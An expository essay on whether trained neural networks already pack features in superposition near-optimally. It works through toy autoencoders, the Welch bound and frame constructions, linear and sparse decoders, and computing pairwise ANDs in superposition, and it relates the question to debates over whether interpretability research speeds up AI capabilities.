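# Do trained neural networks already use superposition near-optimally?

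## What superposition is and what "near-optimal" would mean

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, one list per layer, and computes each list from the ones before it. The length of a layer's list is the layer's width, m, or its number of dimensions. In a large language model the width is a few thousand, yet the model seems to represent far more concepts than that. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts thousands of dimensions per layer with millions of distinct concepts.

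Superposition is the leading explanation. A network in superposition represents more properties of its input in a layer than the layer has dimensions, by letting the patterns that stand for those properties overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with small networks trained on artificial data. It is still, strictly speaking, a hypothesis that large language models do the same, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of how networks work internally).

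If networks do pack information this way, gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network by adjusting its weights step by step to lower a measure of error (the loss), may already find packings about as good as any. In that case, a better theory of superposition would explain networks without making them much more efficient. This matters for judging whether interpretability research speeds up AI capabilities. A commenter on the forum post *Interpretability externalities case study* mostly expects a solution to superposition to do net harm for that reason, while the researcher Neel Nanda, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, judged a better understanding of it well worth the risk. Both judgments depend partly on how much more efficient that understanding could make networks.

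### Features, directions and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents: that a passage is in French, say, or that it mentions a dog. The usual model gives each feature a direction in the layer's m-dimensional space. If feature i has the value xᵢ on some input and the direction wᵢ, the layer holds the sum

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_d w_d

where d is the number of features. Word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, supply the best-known illustration, which Elhage and colleagues cite: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives roughly "queen". Some concepts fit this picture badly, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

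The simplest way to decode a feature is to take the dot product of h with that feature's direction. If all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, this returns every value exactly. But an m-dimensional space has room for only m such directions, so when d exceeds m, some pairs must have nonzero dot products. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1. When the first feature has the value 1 and the second is absent, the decoder reads 0.1 for the second instead of 0. This error is called interference, and it adds up across active features. If twenty active features each added 0.1, the decoder would read 2 for an absent feature, twice the correct reading for a feature with the value 1.

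Overlap is still workable for two reasons. First, the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension m, for a fixed tolerance. Second, features are sparse, meaning that only a few of them, k, are active on any one input, so most of the possible interference never occurs. Mathematicians who work on compressed sensing had long known that sparsity often makes it possible to recover a list of numbers from far fewer measurements than it has entries.

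Overlapping directions are useful only if something can read them, so the definition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires both that the directions overlap and that a single decoder recovers every feature to a stated accuracy. Many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties, but this does not prove superposition. For example, if two features lie along the perpendicular axes of two neurons, rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both. The feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other.

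### The toy autoencoder

Much of the theory starts from one small model, which Elhage and colleagues introduced. Its input x is a list of d invented feature values. Each value is zero with some fixed probability, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and d columns, and column i is the direction wᵢ. Multiplying by W packs the features into h. Multiplying h by the transpose, Wᵀ, takes its dot product with every direction, so the same directions are used for writing and reading. The bias b then adds a constant to each reading, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between features.

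Those last two steps reduce the interference. True values are never negative, so when an absent feature has a negative reading, ReLU corrects it to zero and leaves positive readings unchanged. The bias removes small positive interference, but it also lowers correct readings. With b = −0.1, a false reading of 0.1 drops to zero, but a feature with a true value of 1 now reads 0.9. The trained models compensate by lengthening their feature directions slightly.

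Training adjusts W and b to minimise the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features, where the weight Iᵢ sets how much feature i matters. Representing another feature lowers this loss, but the resulting overlap raises it. Without the ReLU, overlap never gives a net reduction in loss, so a linear network with 20 features and 5 dimensions represents only the five most important features, however sparse the data. With the ReLU, the same network still represents five when features are dense, but it represents more as they become rarer.

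### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, a layer with one dimension represents two features. Each feature is on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0), independently of the other. The first feature has direction +1 and the second has direction −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. The readouts are ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

If neither feature is on, h = 0 and both readings are correctly zero. If only the first is on, h = 1, and if only the second is on, h = −1; the decoder reads both cases correctly. If both are on, they cancel to give h = 0, so the decoder reads both as zero and is wrong by 1 on each. Both are on with probability p², so the expected total squared error is 2p². The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and always read the second as zero. This is wrong by 1 whenever the second is on, so the expected squared error is p.

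At p = 0.05, sharing the dimension gives a loss of 0.005, while dropping a feature gives 0.05, ten times as much. At p = 0.6, sharing gives the larger loss, 0.72 compared with 0.6 for dropping. The two losses are equal at p = 1/2.

The comparison depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues note that a decoder could guess the dropped feature's average instead of zero, which cuts the error of dropping from p to p(1−p). The shared code with its ReLU decoder then has lower error only when p < 1/3. But a fair comparison would improve the shared code's decoder too. When h = 0, an ideal decoder would guess the probability that both features are on, p²/(p² + (1−p)²). With that change, sharing has lower error at every p except 1/2, where the two codes tie.

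| Code | Decoder | Expected error | p = 0.05 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, +1 and −1 | ReLU | 2p² | 0.005 | 0.72 |
| Shared, +1 and −1 | best linear | p(1−p) | 0.0475 | 0.24 |
| Shared, +1 and −1 | best of any kind | 2p²(1−p)² / (p² + (1−p)²) | 0.005 | 0.22 |
| One stored, one dropped | reads zero | p | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| One stored, one dropped | guesses the average | p(1−p) | 0.0475 | 0.24 |

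The linear row shows why the toy model needs its ReLU. A linear decoder leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained at every p, so sharing is no better than dropping one feature and guessing its average. At p = 0.6, changing only the decoder changes which code is better. Calling a packing "the best" therefore requires specifying how rare the features are, how they are decoded, and how errors are scored.

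The conclusion is much more robust for rare features, and it holds at any width. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) starts from m features on m perpendicular directions and adds one more, pointing directly opposite one of the originals. The benefit grows with how often the new feature fires, while the harm grows with how often the opposed pair fires together. For independent features, that is roughly the square of the new feature's frequency, which is much smaller when features are rare. So an arrangement without superposition is never optimal in this setting. It is harder to determine which of the many overlapping arrangements is best and whether training finds it.

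### The argument and the reply

Nobody seems to have published the argument for near-optimality in one place. Its parts lie scattered over research papers and forum comments, and they fit together roughly like this:

1. Trained networks already pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions.
2. Gradient descent finds packings close to the best possible, because a worse packing means a higher loss and training drives the loss down.
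3. A better theory of superposition could make networks more efficient only by improving the packing.
4. So there is little efficiency left for such a theory to deliver.

On the first premise, Barez and colleagues write that gradient descent can pack far more features than neurons into a network unless the architecture constrains it. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the output layers of four families of open language models. They concluded that these layers are strongly superposed, assuming that each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as one feature.

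The second premise has some support, but it is limited. Elhage and colleagues observe that slightly more or less superposition should leave a trained model's loss unchanged, since otherwise training would have moved the model. This argument covers only small changes. The loss is flat at every local minimum, including poor ones, and a better packing may exist at a different minimum. The toy models of Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In these models, the directions of the most frequent features started out random and ended up much closer to an ideal equal-angle arrangement, without quite reaching it.

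The third premise rests mostly on general pessimism about clever design. One commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* says the Bitter Lesson applies to almost all attempts to build extra structure into networks. The Bitter Lesson is the computer scientist Rich Sutton's thesis that general methods with more computing power end up beating hand-crafted ones. Exceptions mentioned in the same discussion include attention, residual connections and layer normalisation. These exceptions are important because practically every large language model uses some form of them.

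One can reply by rejecting the third premise while granting that networks pack features, and even that they pack them well. Gradient descent sets the weights, but people choose the width, the training loss, how sparse the activations or weights should be, and how to compress the finished network. Explicit knowledge of feature geometry might improve any of those choices. For example, Liu and colleagues propose that training methods and architectures that encourage superposition could let smaller models match larger ones. They point to nGPT, which keeps its internal vectors at unit length and trains faster, and they interpret it as promoting superposition. But if ordinary language models are already strongly superposed without special encouragement, as their own measurements suggest, it is unclear how much encouragement could add.

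### Three gaps behind one word

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "near-optimal", which doesn't specify which optimum the trained network is close to. It could mean that any one of at least three different gaps is small.

The *arrangement gap* is the difference between the packing that training found and the best packing for the same network and loss. The second premise is only about this gap. Even in toy models, the gap is not always zero. When Elhage and colleagues trained models with a two-dimensional hidden layer, gradient descent often worked poorly, so they had to fit each model several times and keep the run with the lowest loss. They report that three dimensions were much easier, so the problem may shrink as layers widen.

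The *objective gap* is the difference between the loss in use and a better one. Gradient descent may minimise a loss perfectly even if that loss was badly chosen. Liu and colleagues give an example with weight decay, a standard training term that pulls weights towards zero. With enough decay, their toy models represented only about as many features as they had dimensions. When they replaced the decay with a push towards unit length, the models represented nearly all the features and had lower reconstruction error at the same width. Each network may still have packed its features well for the objective it was trained on.

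The *architecture gap* is the difference between the present design and a better one. Elhage and colleagues, who built the toy model, doubt that the present design is the best. In an ordinary network, every neuron uses computation on every input, so sharing neurons among features saves computation. If idle neurons used none, they reason, each shared neuron could be split into dedicated ones without extra computation, which would remove the interference. Mixture-of-experts models come partway to this condition, because they run only some blocks of neurons on each input. A contributor to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* sees little indication that current architectures, products of "not-very-educated guesswork", come anywhere near what the hardware and data allow. This opinion has no measurement behind it, but someone who holds it can accept that packing is perfect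 and still expect large gains from a better architecture.

The argument's conclusion follows only if all three gaps are small. The content of a theory of superposition also matters. The same post suggests that a sparse coding scheme, which describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few features, is less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Reading features out of a finished network doesn't change the network, but an insight into transformers might close the architecture gap.

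### Which resource is running out

Anyone making a claim about remaining improvement, or headroom, also has to specify what stays fixed while the network improves. This could be width, parameters (the number of weights), bits, or arithmetic (the operations a network performs on each input). Shi and colleagues count seven different quantities that people call a layer's "capacity", and a saving in one does not necessarily carry over to another.

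A network can use width efficiently and still need many parameters. If a layer holds a million features in 1,000 dimensions, a linear decoder that reads out all of them needs a billion weights, one for each pair of dimension and feature. A network that uses only some of the features needs fewer, and how many fewer depends on what the next layer computes. Computing new features from the stored ones may need additional parameters.

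If each of a layer's m numbers can take L distinguishable levels, the layer has at most Lᵐ distinguishable states, or m log₂ L bits, however its feature directions are arranged. Superposition can work within this limit because sparse inputs take few bits to describe. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes on the order of 1,300 bits (k log₂(d/k), with k = 100 and d = 1,000,000), while specifying an arbitrary on-off pattern of a million features takes a million bits. Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, but it doesn't change the width or the number of weights.

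Using a narrower layer can increase the amount of arithmetic needed. A decoder that solves a small optimization problem for every input can recover many active features from a narrower layer than a single linear map can, but it requires more computation. Mixture-of-experts models make the reverse trade, using more parameters but less arithmetic per input. Elhage and colleagues consider arithmetic the real constraint, and their preliminary comparison suggests that superposition is not optimal if one counts only the neurons that fire, though they give no numbers for it. Four years later, Shi and colleagues found no general result in the literature showing that superposition makes networks more efficient in parameters or in the arithmetic of running them.

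## Theory: how closely feature directions can be packed

Better placement of features can help a network only if the best arrangements are much better than one reached without optimization. A useful baseline is to draw each feature's direction independently and uniformly at random. If training does at least as well as this baseline, the arrangement gap is at most the difference in quality between random directions and the best possible ones.

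Random directions have almost the lowest possible average overlap, but their largest overlap is several times that of arrangements mathematicians know how to build.

### The least total overlap

Give every direction length 1 and make the d directions the columns of W, as in the toy autoencoder. The table WᵀW then has ones on its diagonal and the overlaps everywhere else. Shi and colleagues derive a minimum for the sum of the squared overlaps. The argument has three steps:

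1. The diagonal entries of WᵀW add up to d. For any square table, this sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues (for a symmetric table like this one, the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes). So the eigenvalues add up to d.
2. W has only m rows, so at most m eigenvalues are nonzero. If m numbers add up to d, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to d/m. The squared eigenvalues therefore add up to at least m(d/m)² = d²/m.
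3. For a symmetric table, the squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves the overlaps:

sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all i ≠ j ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m

An arrangement that reaches this minimum is called a tight frame. Five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon form a tight frame in two dimensions, with a total squared overlap of 5 × 3/2 = 7.5.

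The mean squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the overlap is the second direction's first coordinate. The squares of the second direction's m coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/m.

For 16,384 features in a layer of width 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/768, or about 0.00130. The minimum possible is 15,616/(768 × 16,383), or about 0.00124, so random directions are about 5% above it. They would need 806 dimensions to match the minimum possible in 768.

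The relative difference shrinks as features are added. A feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to (d − 1)/m on average for random directions, and to (d − m)/m at the minimum. The difference is (m − 1)/m, which is always less than 1. In the worked case the two sums are 21.3 and 20.3.

### The largest overlap

The largest of a set of numbers is at least as large as their average. Applied to the squared overlaps, this gives the Welch bound:

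largest |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

The bound is close to 1/√m when features far outnumber dimensions (*A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, 2026). In the worked case, it is about 0.035.

Random directions do much worse than this. The overlap between two of them roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√m. Each feature has d − 1 such overlaps, and the largest is usually about √(2 ln d) standard deviations from zero, or near √(2 ln d / m). In the worked case, this formula gives 0.16. That is a slight overestimate at this size, and the typical value is between 0.14 and 0.15, about four times the Welch bound.

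This is the largest overlap for one typical feature, but the Welch bound applies to the worst pair in the whole set. A formula for large dimensions in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) gives an overlap of about 0.22 for the worst random pair, or six times the bound.

The two measures lead to different conclusions because arranging the directions carefully can hardly reduce the total overlap but can spread that overlap more evenly. In any arrangement of these 16,384 features, a feature's squared overlaps add up to at least 20.3 on average. With random directions, a few overlaps are far larger than is typical and many are near zero.

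Typical interference on ordinary inputs depends on the mean squared overlap between features. If 20 features are active, each with the value 1, and their overlaps with another feature have random signs, the interference on that feature's reading is typically about √(20/768), or 0.16. Because this calculation uses only the mean squared overlap, better placement would do little to reduce the interference. The largest overlap matters when two strongly overlapping features are often active together, or when readings must be accurate for every possible combination of features.

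### When an arrangement can reach the Welch bound

An arrangement reaches the Welch bound only if it is an equiangular tight frame, which is a tight frame whose overlaps all have the same size. Three directions at 120 degrees to each other in a plane form one, with overlaps of size 1/2. The six diagonals of an icosahedron form another in three dimensions, with overlaps of about 0.45.

Such frames are rare. *Polyphase equiangular tight frames and abelian generalized quadrangles* (2016) gives two conditions that they must meet. First, a frame of d vectors in m real dimensions must have d ≤ m(m + 1)/2. This is because each vector wᵢ defines a symmetric m × m matrix wᵢwᵢᵀ, these matrices are linearly independent when the vectors are equiangular, and the space of symmetric m × m matrices has dimension m(m + 1)/2. For m = 768 the limit is 295,296, so 16,384 vectors are allowed. Second, except in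 a few special cases, two expressions in m and d must be odd integers. One of them is the reciprocal of the Welch bound, which here is about 28.4 and so not an integer. Therefore no equiangular tight frame has 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions, and the largest overlap between that many vectors must be greater than the Welch bound of about 0.035.

Frames with the full m(m + 1)/2 vectors are even rarer. *Frames over finite fields* (2020) described it as an open problem whether any exist outside dimensions 2, 3, 7 and 23. Complex coordinates allow up to m² vectors, but *The Singer–Zauner gap for equiangular tight frames* (Fickus and Jasper, 2026) ruled out every size strictly between m² − m + 1 and m². The proof originated from an internal OpenAI model.

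### Can clever placement beat random placement?

If the Welch bound is out of reach, random placement might still be close to the best achievable. Suppose no two directions may overlap by more than ρ. Each direction then excludes a cap-shaped region of the sphere around itself. Dividing the area of the sphere by the area of one cap gives room for roughly (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2) directions. Setting this equal to d and solving for ρ gives about √(2 ln d / m), which is the same formula as for random directions, so by this argument careful placement would gain essentially nothing.

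The cap formula gives only a lower limit on how many directions fit. If we place directions one at a time, each outside all the earlier caps, there is room for another until the caps cover the whole sphere, so at least this many fit. But the caps can overlap heavily, so many more may fit. Getting an upper limit from areas requires caps that cannot overlap, which have half the angular radius. That calculation allows about 2^(m/2) directions even when ρ is close to zero, which is far too many to be informative.

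Even the one-at-a-time method does better than drawing directions purely at random. In the worked case, rejecting any random direction that overlaps an earlier one by more than 0.15 lowers the worst overlap from about 0.22 to 0.15, and more than half the draws are still accepted at the end.

Explicit constructions do much better. *Maximal Orthoplectic Fusion Frames from Mutually Unbiased Bases and Block Designs* (Bodmann and Haas, 2016) builds on sets of "mutually unbiased" bases. In m dimensions, each basis consists of m perpendicular directions, and any two directions from different bases have an overlap of size exactly 1/√m. When m is a power of 4, there are m/2 + 1 such bases. In 256 dimensions, that gives 129 bases with 33,024 directions in total and no overlap above 1/16.

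A layer of width 768 has room for three perpendicular blocks of 256 dimensions. Spreading 64 bases over the three blocks as evenly as possible gives exactly 16,384 directions, and this arrangement is better than random placement on every measure:

| Overlap, for d = 16,384 and m = 768 | Random directions | 64 bases in three blocks | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared | 0.00130 | 0.00124 | 0.00124 |
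| Largest for a typical feature | 0.14–0.15 | 0.0625 | – |
| Largest for any pair | about 0.22 | 0.0625 | 0.035 |

Random directions would need more than ten times the width to keep every overlap below 1/16. In 4,096 dimensions, a width found in larger models, the same construction gives 8.4 million directions with no overlap above 1/64 (about 0.016), while the worst pair among as many random directions would overlap by about 0.12. *Two are better than one* (2011) catalogues other frames with small overlaps.

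Keeping the largest overlap between directions small doesn't guarantee that a layer can store combinations of features. In four dimensions, one of the mutually unbiased bases consists of the coordinate axes, and another includes the directions (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½). The first two axes add up to (1, 1, 0, 0), and so do these two directions. If each of the four directions stood for a feature, the layer would hold the same numbers whichever pair was active, and no decoder could distinguish the pairs. In the standard construction for 256 dimensions, sixteen directions from one basis can have the same sum as sixteen from another. Random directions are very unlikely to produce matching sums if the layer is wide enough for the number of active features. An arrangement with the smallest possible pairwise overlaps may therefore be a worse code than a random one.

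### The best known limits on every arrangement

If 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions are arranged to minimize the largest overlap between any two of them, that overlap is between 0.035 and 0.0625. Published tables don't give the exact value because, as Luisto (2025) explains in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, the literature concentrates on dimensions up to about 32 or on what happens as the dimension goes to infinity, and the widths of language models fall in between.

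*New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) restates a theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon, which implies that any arrangement keeping every overlap below ε needs a width of at least a constant times ln d / (ε² ln(1/ε)). Random directions need a width of order ln d / ε², so even perfect placement can reduce the width by at most a factor of order ln(1/ε). Mutually unbiased bases achieve a reduction of this order.

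If the permitted overlap instead stays fixed as the dimension m grows, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially, like e^(cm). For a permitted overlap of 0.1, the one-at-a-time method guarantees a c of about 0.0050, and the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound, stated in *Sphere packing bounds via spherical codes* (2012), limits c to about 0.0176. For the same number of features, clever placement could therefore reduce the width by a factor of up to 3.5 compared with the one-at-a-time method, or not at all. The argument from caps may be right in this regime, where the features vastly outnumber m².

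Progress on narrowing the range has been slow. *On linear programming bounds for spherical codes and designs* proves that the technique behind the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound can't bring the upper limit below the midpoint between the best known upper and lower bounds. *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds* (Barg, 2026) reports that OpenAI improved the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound in August 2026. Barg gives numbers for the closely related case of binary codes, which correspond to directions whose coordinates are all plus or minus 1/√m. At the code distance that matches an overlap of 0.1, the upper limit fell from 0.025266 to 0.025257 bits per dimension, while known codes are guaranteed to reach only 0.0072.

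### How much the decoder matters

The results so far assume that the network reads each feature along the same direction it uses to write it. Reading along a separate direction, called a probe, can reduce the error. Shi and colleagues compare the errors for uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance. Reading along the writing directions gives a total squared error of at least d(d − m)/m times that variance. The best linear probes reduce the error to d − m times the variance, which is 21 times smaller than that minimum in the worked case. They achieve this for every arrangement of writing directions that spans the layer, so the arrangement doesn't affect this error.

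Even the reduced error is 95% of the features' total variance, so linear reading alone works poorly. Adding a threshold helps a lot when features are sparse. In the earlier example of 20 active features with random directions, a decoder that counts every reading above 0.5 as an active feature finds nearly all 20, along with about 16 false positives.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear map to read all d features to within an error of ε. This bound must hold on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. If every overlap between feature directions is below ε/k, the k active features add at most ε of error in total. Random directions meet this condition once the width is of order k² ln d / ε².

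They also proved that no choice of writing directions and probes can do much better, since the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) for a fixed error tolerance ε. In a narrower layer, Alon's theorem implies that any large enough group of features contains a pair in which one feature disturbs the other's probe by more than ε/k. A theorem about graphs then shows that at least 2k features disturb some probe by this much. At least k of these disturbances have the same sign, so if those k features are active together, the combined error exceeds ε.

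Clever placement can therefore reduce the width needed for guaranteed linear reading by at most a factor of about log k, ignoring constants. Garg and colleagues also found arrangements in which linear reading works even though the writing directions of different features are nearly parallel, because each probe is almost perpendicular to the other features' writing directions.

A better decoder can reduce the required width much further. In compressed sensing, the decoder uses sparse optimization to find, among all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed h, the one with the smallest total absolute value. With suitable directions, including random ones, this exactly recovers every list with k active features from a width of order k log(d/k), so the dependence on k is linear instead of nearly quadratic.

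However, most of the k² comes from requiring the decoder to work for every combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, analysed random directions and a fixed set of active features, and allowed a small chance of failure. Interference then partly cancels, so a linear decoder needs a width of only order k log d.

| Decoder | Inputs it must handle | Width, up to constants | For k = 20, d = 16,384 |
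|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | every combination | k² ln d | 3,900 |
| One linear map | typical combinations | k ln d | 190 |
| Sparse optimization | every combination, exactly | k ln(d/k) | 130 |

The constants are sizable. With an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Garg and colleagues' formula for random directions gives a width of about 77,000 for the first row. Vompa's formula gives about 2,400 for the second. These widths suffice, but the true requirements may be lower. Both rows use the same directions and decoder, so the thirtyfold difference comes entirely from their different definitions of success.

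### Could the next layer use a better decoder?

In a network, the next layer has to read the features without a separate decoder. A standard layer applies a linear map, adds a bias and then applies a function such as ReLU. Garg and colleagues proved that if such a layer must work for every combination of on-off features, it needs nearly the same k² growth in width as a linear map alone. The bias and ReLU act on each reading after interference has been added. When an inactive feature's reading on one input exceeds an active feature's reading on another, no increasing function can separate the two cases. ReLU can still remove many small errors, as it does in the toy autoencoder.

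Several layers together might do better, and Garg and colleagues leave open the case of two-layer decoders. Sparse optimization can run as a sequence of simple steps: estimate the active features, calculate the h they would produce, and correct the estimates by comparing that h with the real one. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement learned versions of such procedures, so this kind of decoding is possible in principle. Vompa acknowledges that nobody knows how much language models use it.

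The full procedure would also be difficult to run in practice because it keeps a running estimate for every feature, which would take 16,384 numbers in the worked case. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer, so it could only run the procedure on a fraction of the features at a time or with a more compact scheme. Extra decoding steps also use up layers or need new ones, so a gain from them would count as part of the architecture gap, even if the features were already perfectly placed.

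Vompa tested iterative decoders from outside the network, using sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to express a network's activations as combinations of a few features. On the vision model CLIP, 16 correction steps raised the share of variance explained from 70% to 76%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, replacing the real activations with a standard autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.100. With 16 correction steps, the increase was 0.132. A different iterative method, which finds one feature at a time and subtracts it, reduced the increase to 0.041. So a better decoder can recover more from the same activations, but this doesn't show that the model itself does so.

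### Features that differ from one another

The packing bounds treat all features as interchangeable, but when some features are active more often than others, placement can matter far more than the 5% in the worked case.

Suppose that 400 of the 16,384 features account for 90% of all activity. Each of these has its own perpendicular dimension, and the other 15,984 have random directions in the remaining 368 dimensions. The frequent features then cause no interference. Each rare feature causes squared errors that total about 43 across all the other readings, but rare features account for only a tenth of the activity, so the average is about 4.3. If all the features had random directions in the full space, the average would be 21.3. Reserving dimensions for the common features therefore reduces interference fivefold, even though the rare features are still placed at random.

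Importance has a similar effect. In one simplified model that Shi and colleagues review, the best solution gives the most important features their own dimensions, drops the least important, and has the rest share dimensions. The training loss already reflects both frequency and importance, so training may find such allocations without anyone deriving them from theory.

Features can also be correlated. "Christmas" and "December" often occur together, and Vompa notes that giving them similar directions can help decoding, because each then strengthens the other's reading. But it makes decoding harder for unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July". Minimising overlap would keep the two directions apart and lose the benefit, so it isn't always the right goal.

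Some features take up more than one dimension. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some concepts in several dimensions and some quantities along curves. Packing these features means arranging planes and larger subspaces instead of single directions. Bodmann and Haas construct some optimal packings for subspaces with half the dimensions of the whole space, but note that mathematicians know even less about general constructions for subspaces than for lines.

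## Theory: how much computation can share neurons

A layer that only stores features passes on existing values, but the next layer usually has to compute something new from them, such as whether a passage is both in French and about a dog. Computing features takes many more neurons than storing them. If only a few features are active at once, the number that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for broad families of tasks, the number of new features a layer can compute grows more slowly than m².

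The usual test problem is the pairwise AND. Each of d inputs is either 1 (active) or 0, and at most k of them are active. The AND of two inputs is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, so computing every AND this way would take 499,500 neurons.

### Many ANDs from few neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how to manage with far fewer. Their "universal AND" construction makes the AND of every pair readable at once:

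1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs. Each possible connection exists with probability p and has a weight of 1.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. If two or more of its connected inputs are active, it outputs their number minus one. Otherwise it outputs zero.
3. To read the AND of a particular pair, average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both inputs.

If both inputs are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1, so the average is at least 1. If only one is active, a neuron outputs zero unless it also connects to another active input. These extra connections raise the average to about (k − 1)p. If neither is active, a neuron outputs zero unless it connects to at least two other active inputs, which is rarer still.

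A small p therefore keeps the errors low. But each pair shares only about mp² neurons, so if p is too small, the average covers too few neurons to be reliable.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs with at most three active, 20,000 neurons, and p = 0.1. Each pair shares about 200 neurons. The reading is at least 1 when both inputs are active, about 0.2 when one is, and about 0.03 when neither is. If we count readings above 0.5 as 1, the probability of a mistake for a given input pattern and a pair with one active member is below 10⁻¹⁴, and there are about 5 × 10¹¹ such combinations. So one random draw of the connections has a better than 99% chance of giving the right answer for every pair on every allowed input. The 20,000 neurons replace the 499,500 needed at one neuron per AND, so they compute about 25 ANDs per neuron.

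### Why the published width is not yet practical

Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed k, a width of order log⁸ d / ε² is enough to read every AND to within an error of ε. For very large d, this is far less than one neuron per pair, but the bound is less impressive at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ d is about 25 billion at d = 1 million. The width would be that many neurons before including any constant factor or dividing by ε², compared with 500 billion for one neuron per pair. At d = 1,000, the formula gives 97 million neurons, almost 200 times as many as one per pair.

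Much of this excess arises because the proof uses a connection probability p of log² d / √m to keep the argument simple. With p = 0.1, extending the calculation for 1,000 inputs to a million inputs with three active shows that 40,000 neurons are enough. The number of neurons needed rises steeply with k, the number of active inputs. For k = 20 and a smaller p, the same method needs about 16 million neurons, still far fewer than the formula gives.

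However, the construction only makes the ANDs readable. The next layer needs separate weights to read each AND it uses, about 400 per AND in the case with 40,000 neurons. Reading all 500 billion ANDs would take 200 trillion weights, so using far fewer neurons doesn't necessarily reduce the number of parameters.

### Superposed inputs and deeper networks

The construction so far gives every input its own coordinate, which is impossible in a network with a million features in a few thousand dimensions. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer has to estimate their values from the stored vector. This takes no extra step, because the estimating weights and the random connections multiply into one matrix, but the interference then reaches every neuron. Hänni and colleagues' theorem for this case gives a width of order √d / ε², times powers of log d.

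Errors also build up when one such layer feeds another. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with layers that clean up the stored values. To imitate a circuit with n logic gates per layer, their network needs a width of about n^(2/3) k², again times powers of a logarithm, and twice as many layers as the circuit. It imitates the circuit correctly on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the published argument for the deep case is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

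### Random networks already make ANDs readable

Hänni and colleagues also proved that the connections can be random. If a layer's weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution and its biases are zero, a width of order 1/ε², times powers of log d, is enough to make every pairwise AND readable. Here too, each input has its own coordinate.

A readout can compute the AND of two inputs by taking the average output of the neurons where the two inputs' weights have the same sign and subtracting the average output of those where the signs differ. With standard normal weights and only these two inputs active, the averages are 0.80 and 0.33, because weights of opposite sign partly cancel. If only one of the two is active, both averages are 0.40 and the difference is zero. Rescaling the difference gives a reading near 1 when both inputs are active and near 0 when only one is.

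So many readable ANDs in a layer are not evidence that training arranged it well. Similarly, for storage, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) report in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that random directions come within 0.05% of the minimum possible interference when the readout is suited to them. Hänni and colleagues also warn that a probe may detect a concept the network never uses.

### The counting argument

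These constructions show what is enough, and Adler and Shavit counted tasks to show what is necessary. For a fixed set of d' input pairs, the ANDs can be assigned to d' numbered outputs in d'! ways (d' × (d' − 1) × … × 1), and each assignment is a different task. They assumed that a single architecture can perform all of these tasks with suitable weights.

1. Two different tasks need different weights, because the same weights always produce the same answers.
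2. B bits can take only 2ᴮ values, so the weights need about log₂(d'!) bits for almost all the tasks. This is of order d' log d'.
3. A network with a fixed number of m × m layers and a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of m² bits. Its width must therefore be at least of order √(d' log d').

For a million outputs, log₂(d'!) is 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that takes 2.3 million weights, which would fill one square layer of width 1,520.

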